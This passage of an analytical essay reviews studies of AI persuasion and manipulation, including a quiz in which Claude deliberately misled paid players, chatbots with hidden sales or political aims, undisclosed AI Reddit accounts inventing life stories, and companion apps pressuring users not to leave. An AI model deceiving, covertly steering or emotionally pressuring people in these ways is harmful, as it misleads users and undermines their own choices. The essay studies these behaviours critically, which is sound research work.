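These experiments support the claim that AI systems can now out-persuade skilled humans in typed conversation. But an advocate of separate attention has to show that AI systems manipulate people, and that they do so more effectively than humans or differently in a way that matters.

Most of what the experiments measured looks more like rational persuasion than manipulation. Models were most persuasive when told to give facts and evidence, and according to Nature Asia (2025), the participants in Lin and colleagues' study knew that the AI would try to persuade them. Science Media Centre Spain's *Conversations with AI chatbots can significantly influence the direction of the vote* concludes from the two 2025 studies that the chatbots' power comes less from psychological manipulation than from making many fact-based claims. People would probably welcome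 it if a friend changed their mind about the minimum wage with accurate figures.

The donation experiment comes a little closer. Afterwards, people rated their partner on seven techniques for getting donations, and the AI scored higher than the canvassers on all seven. The techniques included appeals to regret and *commitment escalation*, which moves someone from small agreements to larger ones. Salespeople use both, and both can easily become manipulative. But the researchers had told the AI to explain what donations achieve, and they warn that people who felt convinced may have given high marks for everything.

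The experiments that did involve hidden aims, such as the sponsored bookshop and the adviser tested by Sabour and colleagues, had no human manipulator for comparison.

### Whether plausible falsehoods close the gap

False claims are the most obvious link between persuasion and manipulation, because rational persuasion offers evidence that the listener can examine and reject. In the 2025 experiments, more persuasive chatbots tended to be less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, 62% of its claims were rated accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The ratings came from an AI model with web search, which largely agreed with professional fact-checkers on a sample. The researchers estimated that a chatbot with every setting chosen for persuasion would move opinion by 15.9 points and make 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. That is nearly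 seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one for the average chatbot in the experiments. Vargiu and Nai add that in Lin and colleagues' study, chatbots made more inaccurate claims when they argued for right-leaning candidates, even though they were instructed to stay factual.

Listeners in the 2026 experiments mostly didn't notice false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether people thought their partner had lied (a correlation of 0.05), and people felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. The AI made 37 claims in a 14-minute conversation, or one about every 23 seconds, so people could hardly check its evidence, though they could still reject its conclusion.

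The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded participants. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information, and it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. In both sets of experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of opinion. The models' errors look like a by-product of making so many claims. Humans make errors too, and in the 2026 experiments some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, while others were far less accurate.

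*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) is the closest test of outright deception against a human baseline. People took a ten-question quiz for money while either a human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to persuade them to choose a particular answer, which was sometimes wrong. The human persuaders earned more when they succeeded. People followed Claude 88.6% of the time and humans 85.1% when the suggested answer was right, and 45.7% and 35.4% when it was wrong. People who worked alone got 70% of the questions right, compared with 62% for those misled by a human and 55% for those misled by Claude.

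The AI's lead over human persuaders was about three times as large when it was misleading people. This may be because there was more room to lower people's accuracy than to raise it, rather than because AI is especially good at deceit. If people already get 70% of answers right, an honest persuader can add at most 30 points, while a dishonest one can take away up to 70. A second model, DeepSeek v3, also misled people more often than the humans did, by 6.5 points, but that comparison is weaker because the human figures came from the earlier experiment.

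The lead also shrank with practice, starting at about 13 points on the first question and falling by about one point with each further question. People who stayed confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one followed it less afterwards, 60.5% of the time instead of 72.6%. The same experience with a human partner made no detectable difference. Suspicion may therefore protect people better against a chatbot they have caught arguing for a wrong answer than against a person. But a fraudster's chatbot would need only one conversation, and few people see its claims turn out false before they pay.

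Liu and colleagues suspect that Claude was more persuasive partly because it sounded certain, using words such as "completely" and "totally". Hackenburg and colleagues tested this in 2026 and found that their AI persuaders used fewer such words than the humans did. If certainty is not the reason, the quiz does not explain why people believed a wrong answer from Claude more readily than from a person.

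The quiz shows manipulation, at least on accounts that count a deliberate lie, because the researchers chose the wrong answers on purpose. The political experiments are harder to classify because no one intended the errors. On Klenk's account, a campaign could still be at fault for such errors. Its staff can now read that the instructions that persuade best also tend to produce more false claims, so if they use those instructions without checking the claims, they are careless in his sense. A campaign that gave human canvassers an unchecked script would be careless too, but each canvasser would make far fewer claims in an evening than an AI system could.

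## Whether laboratory effects carry over to ordinary life

Most people who argued with a chatbot in these experiments did so because researchers paid them to. They read the replies because that was the task, and they generally stayed until the end. A campaign or a fraudster has to find people first, and those people can ignore the message, leave halfway, distrust the sender or ask someone else. So Hackenburg and colleagues show that AI out-persuades champion debaters within a conversation, but they don't show how often such conversations happen in ordinary life.

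People may also not act on the answers they give in a survey. In the election experiments by Lin and colleagues, about one in ten people in Canada and Poland switched their voting intention, but David Rand, one of the researchers, cautioned that "voting intentions aren't the same as actual votes", according to Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025). This worry is now weaker, because the donation experiment affected real donations and *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizable effects on political behaviour. But those effects also come from people whom researchers had already brought into the conversation.

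### Receiving and accepting

In 1992 the political scientist John Zaller described persuasion as a two-step process in which a voter first receives a message and then accepts or rejects it. If 2% of an audience receive a message and 10% of those accept it, the message changes the minds of 0.2% of the audience. Most persuasion experiments measure only acceptance, because the researchers make sure every participant receives the message.

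*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments comparing Claude with political videos. In the first, with 5,198 Americans, some participants watched a three-minute video in which a teacher described excellent students who could not afford college because of their immigration status. Others exchanged typed messages with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which argued for the same policy of letting such students pay lower fees. The video and the chatbot each raised support by about 13 percentage points, and about 5 points remained five weeks later. In the second experiment, which covered three issues, real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds persuaded people at least as well as a newer Claude model. Since the chatbots and videos were about equally persuasive, the comparison depended on the cost of reaching people.

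To estimate the cost of persuading people with a chatbot, Chen and colleagues bought advertisements on Meta's platforms that invited people to talk to one. They spent $199.74 and got 55 conversations in which the person typed at least one message, or $3.68 per conversation including computing. If each conversation has a lasting effect of 5 percentage points, gaining one supporter takes 20 conversations and costs about $74. Offering people a dollar to talk lowered this to $53, and recruiting them through Prolific, a website where people take surveys for money, lowered it to $48. The estimate for an ordinary video advertisement was $100 per supporter.

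These figures make the chatbot look cheaper than it probably is. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of a video's effect would survive when it ran as a YouTube advertisement. The median answer was 14%, with a range of 1% to 60%. The $100 estimate uses the lowest answer, so it cuts the advertisement's effect by 99% but doesn't reduce the chatbot's at all. With the median answer, an advertisement would cost about $7 per supporter gained, far less than any of the chatbot figures. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both assumptions. They also found that people recruited through Prolific were more willing to engage than people recruited through Meta, which is another reason to doubt that the chatbot would keep its full effect outside a survey. Newer models, which have since outperformed advertisements in the team's experiments, would narrow the cost gap but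 not close it.

Nearly all of the $3.68 paid for attention. Computing accounted for only about 5 cents, so cheaper AI would hardly lower the price. The imaginary fraud gang paid 20p per chatbot conversation and stole £300 from each victim on average. If it had to buy conversations at Meta's prices, it would pay nearly £3 for each one and nearly £300 for each victim, and would barely break even. Real criminals have cheaper ways to find strangers, such as bulk text messages, but the example shows that the chatbot's cost advantage depends on somebody else supplying the audience.

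### Distrust and rival messages

In *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy* (2025), Felix Simon, who studies AI and news at Oxford, expects people to find reasons to discount chatbots, as they already do with politicians and newspapers they dislike. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) offers some evidence for this. In the study, 2,144 Americans discussed a mistaken belief about economic policy with ChatGPT. A short message beforehand, saying that the chatbot was biased against their party, reduced its persuasive effect by 28%. In a real campaign, parties would willingly send their supporters such messages.

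Merely knowing that a chatbot wants to persuade seems to protect people less. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of belief in conspiracy theories, researchers told some participants that the AI would try to change their minds. Their belief still fell by 9.1 points, which was 1.8 points less than without the announcement, a difference that could easily be chance. Perhaps people discount what an opponent says more than what an open advocate says. Even a 28% reduction leaves most of the effect in place, so distrust alone would not make a strong laboratory effect disappear.

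Distrust could matter more by keeping people from talking to a chatbot at all. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to judge descriptions of campaign contact that came from either a human or a chatbot and aimed either to inform or to persuade. In both countries people judged the chatbot less acceptable and more threatening to their freedom, expected less benefit from it, and thought worse of the organisation behind it. Openly persuasive contact drew similar negative reactions.

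Jungherr and Rauchfleisch infer that automated persuasion may face significant limits on exposure. Their results support this less clearly than one might expect. Willingness to take part was the only one of their six measures on which the chatbot did not do consistently worse, and in the United States even an openly persuasive purpose did not clearly lower it. People were also reacting to a description, which is easier to dislike than a polite message that arrives while they are bored. The results more firmly support the finding that a campaign that uses AI openly can lose goodwill, whether or not anybody talks to its chatbot.

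Experiments also leave the persuader unopposed. Lin and colleagues' chatbots moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris and likely Harris voters 2.3 points towards Trump. If both American campaigns had used these chatbots, each reaching only the other side's voters, and the two sides had been the same size, much of the two effects would have cancelled out, and the average voter would have moved 0.8 points towards Harris. Opposing messages usually protect voters in this way during elections, but a customer alone with a shop's assistant usually has no such protection, and a fraudster will try to keep the victim from talking to anyone else.

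### A headline effect scaled down

Reply rates from a real campaign illustrate the effect of these limits. In the 2026 American midterms, the Democratic consultancy Vector Political used AI to text voters. One of its partners told CBS News, in *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026), that the firm had sent over 3 million messages, which led to over 35,000 conversations. That is about 1.2 conversations for every 100 messages.

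The headline effect is the 13 points that Chen and colleagues found. About 5 of those points, or 38%, remained five weeks later. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly found in 2025 that 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. Multiplying the headline effect, the share that remains and the reply rate gives the shift in the whole audience a month later. The last column replaces the reply rate with an invented 30%, for an assistant that people already use every day.

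| | Campaign texts | Paid advertisement on Meta | Everyday assistant (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share who have a conversation | 1.2% | 0.9% | 30% |
| Effect straight afterwards (points) | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Share of the effect left | 38% | 38% | 38% |
| Shift in the whole audience (points) | 0.06 | 0.04 | 1.5 |

For the campaign texts, the calculation reduces the estimated effect from 13 percentage points to 0.06, or about six people in every 10,000. Among 3 million voters, about 1,750 would be expected to change their minds, compared with 390,000 if the headline number applied.

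Even this may be too many, because people who answer a campaign's text often support it already. But the firm probably texted some people more than once. If it sent everyone three messages, the share who talked would be three times as high, and the shift would still be under 0.2 points. The Meta column is based on the 8,253 people who saw an advertisement offering a dollar, 73 of whom typed at least two messages to the chatbot.

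The share of people who have a conversation makes by far the biggest difference. If the effect never faded, the first column would rise only to 0.15 points. An assistant that reached 30% of its users would have ten times that effect, even with fading. The company that runs a popular assistant, or anyone who could secretly influence it, would not have to find an audience, but they might not be able to turn ordinary use into persuasion.

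### Eight weeks of covert argument

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this in a preregistered experiment that randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot built to argue secretly against each person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. A second group used an unmodified version of the chatbot. The third group also used the unmodified version, but then had one conversation in which an AI openly tried to persuade them.

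Eight weeks of covert arguing by a chatbot moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a two-option question about the policy, that is equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. The covert effect is about a sixth of the size researchers conventionally call small. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation.

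This is the best evidence so far on covert political persuasion, because people used the chatbot for weeks and brought up the subject themselves. On the hidden-influence account of manipulation, the covert chatbot counts as manipulative and the open one as merely persuasive, and the covert one was far less effective.

But the result could mean either that hidden arguments are weak or that they are rare because few people chat about economic policy. The 0.034 is an average over the covert group, presumably including people who never raised the topic. If only one in ten had raised it, an effect of 0.34 on those people would produce the same average, and a hidden argument would be about as powerful as an open one. Which explanation is right doesn't matter for forecasting a covert political assistant's effect on a population, since people in ordinary life may not raise the subject either, but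 it matters a great deal for judging the risk to a particular user who talks politics every night.

As with personalisation, a tiny average effect could also hide a large effect on a few people. These might include isolated people who rely on a chatbot for company, and showing harm to them would require separate evidence.

The experiment also covers only one policy, on which people could hear other opinions and had no decision to make during the chat. In the bookshop experiment, by contrast, people were choosing a book, and those steered by the chatbot were nearly three times as likely to choose a sponsored one as people using a search page. Everyone who uses a shop's assistant talks to it, and they choose before any effect can fade, so the two factors that shrank the political effect from 13 points to 0.06 hardly reduce this one. People also care less about which novel they read than about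 economic policy, so we shouldn't expect such large effects for every purchase. Still, Velez and colleagues' result is little reason to expect small effects when people buy used cars or take out loans.

Finally, an assistant that argues whenever a topic comes up is a fairly restrained manipulator. It could instead raise the topic itself, flatter the user, or invent a life story that supports its case.

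### Invented people on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested the invented life story on real people. Between November 2024 and March 2025 they ran undisclosed AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and others argue against it. Software guessed each person's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts. Language models then drafted sixteen replies, another model chose the best one, and the account posted it after a random delay.

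The moderators later released the comments, and *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed all 1,532. The AI claimed a social, professional or personal identity for itself in 43% of them and appealed to invented first-hand experience in 65%. Only 4% cited professional qualifications. The AI was also more adversarial than the forum's human commenters and relied more on outside sources.

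These comments don't show how well the tactic worked. Posters on the forum can award a delta to a comment that changed their mind, and each account reportedly collected between 6 and 12. But people who post there have asked others to argue with them. The released comments also don't show which model wrote which reply, or which replies used the personal information. After an outcry over the deception, Reddit banned the accounts, and the researchers' paper was withdrawn from circulation.

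The episode does show that an operation can reach an audience for almost no money by answering people who want answers. It also shows that such an operation can go unnoticed for months. The moderators seem to have learned of it only when the researchers wrote to them on 17 March 2025, after four months of posting, and users heard about it on 26 April.

### The 2026 midterms

Sceptics' most visible evidence comes from elections. According to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the US midterm elections* (2026), spending on AI-generated political advertisements rose from about $50,000 in 2024 to over $187 million in 2026. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, counted nearly 300 of these advertisements, mostly sponsored by Republicans. One showed James Talarico, a Democratic candidate, defacing a Bible with a crayon. Talarico won, and so did the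 Democrats nationally, as many polls had predicted.

Foreign operations did little better. The analysis firm Graphika studied three groups of China-linked accounts on X and found that most of the attention they received came from their own circles. Saifuddin Ahmed, who also worked on the Reddit analysis, told CNA that operations must first reach people, and that most small ones probably fail to.

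This is decent evidence that AI-made advertisements don't overwhelm voters. It is weaker evidence that they had no effect, since nobody knows how large the Democratic victory would have been without them. Accurate polls don't settle this, because a poll taken after people have seen an advertisement already reflects any effect it had. The advertisements are also weak evidence about chatbots. A video of a crayon and a Bible can't answer a voter's doubts, and CNA reports that many of the scenes were too absurd to believe.

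### What the missing evidence is worth

Karthik Tadepalli generalizes from such cases in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026). He accepts that frontier models persuade better than expert humans in experiments. But he argues that every campaign and intelligence agency can use this technology, so we should see its effects if it worked outside the laboratory, and he finds no evidence of them. He also draws a wider lesson for forecasting AI, because persuasion is one of the few hard-to-score skills for which people can compare test results with real-world events.

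Simon argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026) that the effect might fail to appear because persuasiveness is the "easy" part and getting someone's attention is difficult. The reply rates for campaign texts and Meta advertisements support him. He also thinks the greater danger to democracy may be a loss of trust, if people come to believe that politicians and news media use AI against them, even where this barely happens. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's finding that people think less of organisations that use AI outreach fits that worry, which doesn't depend on anyone changing their vote.

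The absence of visible cases counts for less with chatbots than it would with television, because people talk to chatbots in private. Journalists can collect advertisements and analysts can map fake accounts, but outsiders can't read what an assistant tells millions of people. Velez and colleagues had to build their own chatbot to measure the effect. Even the Reddit accounts, which posted in public for months, escaped notice.

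The privacy of chatbot conversations can't explain away every lack of evidence for manipulation, or no evidence could ever count against the fear of it. How much the lack of evidence proves depends on the size of the effect. If chatbots had swayed a tenth of American voters, somebody would probably have noticed strange results in the places where campaigns used them most. A one-point shift would go unnoticed, since polls often miss by more than that. Researchers who studied private conversations over eight weeks found an effect of about one point.

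Even a shift of one percentage point can decide a close election. The covert chatbot in the experiment argued against each person's view, so it pushed people in both directions. An operator that wanted a particular result would argue only with people who opposed it. Even so, the operator would need many employees to cooperate or remain unaware, and a leak could harm it more than the election result would benefit it.

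Small biases can also accumulate without any such plan. The Oxford Internet Institute's *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds* describes research by Stratis Tsirtsis and colleagues (2026) on tools that improve people's posts. The researchers asked language models to improve human-written texts on contested topics. The models shifted the stance of the posts even when told to preserve their meaning. Different models tended to push the same way, for example towards gun control and against the death penalty, so using several suppliers would not cancel the bias. In simulations of how the altered posts would spread through real networks from X and Facebook, the small changes gradually shifted opinion.

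This avoids the problem of reach, because people see the edited posts while reading what their friends have written. But the shift in opinion happened only in a simulation, and its size depends on how much people adjust their views to the posts they read. The covert experiment gives some reason to think they adjust little. The bias itself is better established. The researchers also recreated a feature on X in which the chatbot Grok explains posts, and found that it was more supportive of posts opposing abortion than of posts defending abortion rights. By removing X's instructions to Grok one at a time, they traced this to a single instruction to challenge mainstream narratives if necessary. A platform could change such an instruction for all its users at once, in a minute.

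Chen and colleagues expect the risk to grow as more people use chatbots and come to trust them, but how much it grows depends largely on which use spreads. Katie Harbath, a political consultant, told CBS News that campaigns are still experimenting with AI texting, and more of it would be easy to arrange. But if campaigns texted all 260 million or so American adults and got Vector's reply rate, about 3 million people would talk, and about 150,000 would still have changed their minds a month later, the same 0.06% of those texted as before. The figure would rise much faster if people began asking their everyday assistants how to vote, because they would have started the conversation themselves and would want an answer.

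## What evidence would show that AI manipulation harms people

A conversation can change someone's vote without harming them, because the new choice may suit them just as well. So the argument's second claim, that AI manipulation harms or wrongs people, needs separate evidence. For those who think manipulation wrongs its target whatever the result, evidence that it happens is nearly enough. Proving that it leaves people worse off takes four steps, each harder than the last.

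| Step | What a study has to show | What design it needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The system uses manipulative tactics | A count of tactics in its conversations, compared with the same system when it has no goal |
| 2 | People then choose differently | Random assignment to the system or an alternative, with choices that people believe are real |
| 3 | The new choices are worse by people's own standards | A record of what each person wanted beforehand, and a free chance to choose again once they know everything |
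| 4 | The loss would not have happened with a human manipulator or an older method | Extra groups that face a human with the same goal, or whatever method the system replaces |

To show that AI manipulation harmed the used-car buyer, evidence would have to establish four things. First, the assistant gave her the line about happy customers. Second, this led her to skip an inspection she would otherwise have paid for. Third, skipping it harmed her, either because the gearbox failed or because she would have wanted the inspection had she known the assistant's instructions. Fourth, neither a salesman on commission nor a poster in the showroom would have talked her out of the inspection.

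The third step refers to people's own standards because other standards make harm too easy to find. A researcher who dislikes risk could count every share purchase as a harm.

### From tactics to choices

Akbulut and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, ran the largest test of the first two steps. It consisted of nine experiments, one for each combination of three subjects (public policy, investment and health supplements) and three countries (Britain, the United States and India). Each of the 10,101 participants rated their view from 0 to 100, learned more about the subject, and then rated their view again. About a third learned by flipping over cards with one-sided information. The rest talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which the researchers had secretly instructed to push one option. In half of these conversations, they also instructed it to use particular manipulative tactics,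 such as appeals to fear. In the other half, they instructed it not to invent information or deceive anyone.

Another language model checked the policy conversations for eight manipulative tactics. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies when the chatbot was instructed to manipulate and in 8.8% when it was not, so a hidden goal was enough to produce some manipulation. Both versions of the chatbot changed people's views on policy more often than the cards did, and made them more willing to sign a petition, though not detectably more willing to donate money. The version instructed to manipulate was no more effective than the other in the policy experiment, but the instruction did help on some measures in the investment and health experiments.

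Within conversations, appeals to fear and guilt were associated with smaller changes of view, and attacks on other groups with larger ones. The chatbot may have used guilt mostly on people who were already refusing, so this doesn't prove that guilt backfires.

Other experiments find a gap between tactics and effects. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), 1,035 people asked a chatbot for everyday advice, such as on loneliness or investing. In some conversations the chatbot had a hidden aim, which could be harmful, such as making the person dependent on it, or good for them. Four existing methods of detecting manipulation failed to predict how far people's beliefs moved. Sabour and colleagues gave one adviser a hidden aim and another the same aim plus a list of psychological strategies. The strategies made almost no difference to how many people moved to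 a harmful option.

The bookshop experiment suggests an explanation. Salvi and colleagues sorted the chatbot's sales techniques into eleven types. The two most strongly associated with people choosing a sponsored book were adding caveats about the other books and describing them flatly. Outright fabrication was rare. An auditor checking for guilt trips and lies would find little wrong with an assistant that was slightly lukewarm about every book but one. These are associations too, since the chatbot chose its own techniques, but they are a reason not to treat a count of tactics as a measure of harm. A system may steer people effectively with few tactics, or use many that are annoying and easy to resist. The count matters more to someone who objects to the tactics themselves.

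### Worse by whose standards

Akbulut and colleagues treated any change towards the chatbot's goal as a stand-in for outcome harm, without trying to measure whether people ended up worse off. The chatbot urged some people towards a risky fund and others towards a safe one, so someone who chose the safe fund because of a sound argument would count the same as someone the chatbot frightened into a choice.

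Sabour and colleagues came closer to showing harm, because some of the options they gave participants were harmful by design. Each of the 233 participants played an imagined person with a problem, such as choosing a fitness tracker on a limited budget. One of the four trackers suited the buyer's stated needs. The others were a suspiciously cheap one that might not exist, one that cost more than the budget, and one whose subscription fees would eventually exceed it. In these financial decisions, participants made harmful choices roughly twice as often when the AI adviser had a hidden aim. Other participants decided how to cope with an emotional problem, such as a quarrel with a close friend. Of these, 42% moved to a harmful option with a manipulative adviser, compared with 13% with a neutral one.

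These effects are large, but the researchers, rather than the participants, set the standards for judging the choices. They made up the buyer's budget, and nobody was really short of money. For the quarrel, they relied on psychological research about which ways of coping usually help, though a particular person may have good reasons to avoid a particular friend.

The neutral adviser also helped people, moving them to the best option in 32% of financial decisions, compared with about 5% for the manipulative advisers. Part of the gap therefore comes from people missing good advice rather than being harmed by manipulation. The experiment can't separate the two effects because it had no group that decided without an adviser.

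In a third experiment, *GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), 179 people spent about half an hour using a chatbot for tasks such as planning meals or drafting a cover letter. For some of them, the chatbot's answers included advertisements for products that fit the conversation and the person's apparent interests. Some of these answers carried a small "Sponsored" link, but about half of the people shown it did not notice it. People rated answers with unlabelled advertisements as more credible and helpful than ordinary ones. When the researchers later asked about advertising in chatbots, many called it manipulative and intrusive.

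In an article on Inside Retail, two of the researchers wrote that the chatbots "influenced people's choices about products". The experiment supports this only weakly, because participants bought nothing, the evidence of influence is mostly self-reported, and each of the six groups had only about 30 people. People's objections are better evidence of process harm, though someone can resent an advertisement and still be happy with the product.

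Only the bookshop experiment asked buyers to judge their own choices with something at stake. Buyers could keep their book or take a dollar instead, and only 30% to 39% of each group kept the book. Steered buyers kept theirs about as often as other people, which Salvi and colleagues took as a sign of genuine conviction. But this is weak evidence, because the test compared each book with a dollar and not with the book the person would otherwise have chosen. Someone steered from a novel worth $6 to her to one worth $2 would keep either, so the test would miss her $4 loss. Some loss seems likely, because the researchers picked the sponsored books at random, without regard to the reader's tastes. A better test would have let people swap their book for any other in the catalogue after learning about the promotion.

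### Apps that discourage leaving

Companion apps offer friendship, romance or emotional support from a chatbot, and many earn more the longer people stay. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) held 200 short conversations with each of six popular apps and said goodbye at the end of each one. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies used some form of emotional pressure, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. Some replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon, as in "You're leaving already?" Others hinted at something the user would miss, or implied that the chatbot would suffer. The sixth app, a well-being service called Flourish, never did this, so companies can evidently avoid it.

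The paper's summary describes these as real farewells, but GPT-4o wrote the user's side of the conversations. The conversations are still good evidence for the first step, because the apps were real products and no researcher had told them to manipulate. To study the effect on people, De Freitas and colleagues had to build their own chatbot. In one experiment, 1,161 American adults talked to it for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. After a neutral reply, people stayed for another 16 seconds on average. After a reply that began "before you go" and promised one more thing, they stayed for 98 seconds. The other four kinds of pressure kept them for 42 to 63 seconds. Curiosity seemed to explain the longest stays. Anger seemed to make people write more but not stay longer, and enjoyment explained neither the extra writing nor the extra time.

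In this experiment, the software told people when to say goodbye and gave them three farewells to choose from, so the wish to leave came partly from the researchers. These goodbyes are therefore weaker evidence than ordinary ones that keeping people made them worse off by their own standards. The delay was also only about 80 seconds. Repeated every evening for a year, it would add up to about eight hours if the trick never wore off, but nobody has measured whether it does.

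In another of their experiments, 1,137 people read the farewell messages and judged the company behind them. The clingy and forceful messages made people more likely to say they would stop using the app. The message hinting at one more thing, which had kept people longest, did not. If real customers react similarly, complaints will discourage the clingy and forceful messages but leave the most effective one in place.

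People do this to one another too. Hosts ask guests whether they are really leaving already, and television writers end episodes on cliffhangers. The study did not compare the chatbot with either.

### Regret in real conversations

Experiments can show what a chatbot is able to do to people, but not how often it happens in ordinary use. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), co-written by researchers at Anthropic, analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with the company's chatbot, Claude, in one week of December 2025. To protect privacy, language models rated the conversations for signs that they might lead users to form false beliefs, make moral judgments that were not really their own, or act in ways that did not fit their values.

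Severe risks were rare. The most common, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At least a moderate risk of some kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software.

The models also flagged conversations in which the harm seemed to have already happened. Users had apparently adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and taken actions that didn't fit their values in 0.018%. In one cluster of about 50 cases, people sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached, often to partners, former partners or relatives, and then regretted it. The summaries include remarks such as "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". These cases are the closest that evidence from actual use comes to the third step, because the users judged the result themselves, without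 a researcher prompting them.

The study is weaker evidence of manipulation. Users had usually asked for the script or the verdict, and often nothing suggests that Claude or anyone else was trying to steer them. If manipulation requires intention, many of these cases are just bad advice. The study also has no comparison group, so someone who sent a cruel message on a chatbot's advice might have sent it on a friend's advice or without any advice. The study may undercount regrets, because it examined each conversation separately and would miss anyone who did not return to the same conversation to complain.

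The study does show that users' ratings are a bad measure of harm. Among conversations that users rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, those with a moderate or severe risk got more approval than average. So did conversations where people seemed to have adopted false beliefs, probably because those users didn't know the beliefs were false. Approval was well below average where people seemed to have acted against their values or adopted moral judgments that were not their own, probably because those users had often voiced regret. A company that relied on user satisfaction to detect manipulation would therefore miss much of it.

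### Delusions after heavy use

The most serious harm that people attribute to chatbots is causing or deepening delusions. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties who came to an emergency department after a week of increasingly disturbed behaviour. A chatbot had apparently confirmed his delusions and contradicted medical advice. The report includes excerpts from his conversations, which is valuable because most accounts of this kind have come from the news. But drugs had brought on his mania, and a single case can't show whether he would have been less ill, or recovered sooner, without the chatbot.

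Larger bodies of evidence are scarce. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (2026) found seven articles on "AI psychosis", a label for delusions linked to chatbot use. Six were conceptual. The seventh tested chatbots on simulated users and found that the chatbots reinforced delusional beliefs to varying degrees, especially when the user only hinted at them. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* (2026) includes an expert commentary and a literature review in its list of cases.

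Even a large collection of true cases would leave the cause unclear. Suppose 20 in every 100,000 adults have a first psychotic episode each year, and 500 million adults use chatbots. Then 100,000 chatbot users would have a first episode each year even if chatbots were harmless, and some would have discussed their delusions with one. Illness can also cause heavy use, since a person in a manic state may hardly sleep and a chatbot is available all night. If using the chatbot then keeps the person awake even longer, the lost sleep could make the illness worse.

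Researchers are mostly careful in their claims about harm. In *Delusions by design?*, Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues (2026) write only that conversations with chatbots "appear to amplify" psychotic thinking. In *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) propose that a user's existing vulnerability interacts with heavy use and with a chatbot's tendency to flatter and invent things, but they call this mechanism provisional.

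The fourth step raises a further doubt, because people also had delusions about earlier technologies. *Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age* (2026) describes patients who believed that smartphones or social media were reading their thoughts, or choosing posts to harass them. If chatbots only supply the subject of a delusion, the same people would probably have had other delusions without them. But a chatbot, unlike a phone, can tell a patient that his delusion is true. So chatbots plausibly make some episodes worse, though a credulous relative or an online forum can also agree with a delusion.

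One useful study would follow a large group of people, with their consent, and record their chatbot use before any of them fell ill, to show whether heavy use or illness came first. Another would compare patients whose chatbots agreed with their delusions with similar patients whose chatbots did not, to see whose episodes lasted longer. Neither would be conclusive, because people who seek out agreement may differ from those who don't.

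### The missing salesman

Akbulut and colleagues compared a chatbot with information cards, and Sabour and colleagues compared one chatbot with another. Neither experiment had a human manipulator, so both provide evidence on whether AI manipulation can harm people, but not on whether it does more harm than human manipulation. The same is true of the experiments on advertising and on companion apps.

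The bookshop experiment covers half of the fourth step, because it compared the chatbot with an older method, a search page. A chatbot that merely listed the sponsored books first sold only slightly more of them than the search page did, 26.8% against 22.4%. Nearly all of the effect came from the sales talk, which a human bookseller could also give.

The quiz experiment comes closest to a complete test because it covers all four steps on a small scale. Players earned money for right answers, and both Claude and paid human persuaders sometimes steered them towards wrong ones. Players misled by Claude got fewer answers right than those misled by a human, who in turn did worse than those who worked alone. But each quiz question has one right answer, whereas the right choice in most decisions that people worry about depends on what the person wants.

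A better study would use a real purchase. Each participant gets £40 to spend on headphones, writes down a budget and ranks the features that matter to them. Software then picks a target pair for each person that fits their list badly. The researchers randomly assign people to choose alone, with a search page that puts the target first, with an honest chatbot, with a human seller who earns commission on the target, or with a chatbot set up to sell the target. The human and the chatbots communicate only by typing, and the researchers don't tell participants which they are talking to. A week later, the researchers tell everyone what happened and let them swap their headphones for any others in the range for free.

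The numbers in the table are invented. They show the share of people in each group who end up with headphones that are clearly worse, by their own list, than others in the range.

| Group | Share with a worse product (invented) |
|---|---|
| Honest chatbot | 20% |
| No adviser | 30% |
| Search page with the target first | 33% |
| Human seller with a hidden goal | 45% |
| Chatbot with the same hidden goal | 55% |

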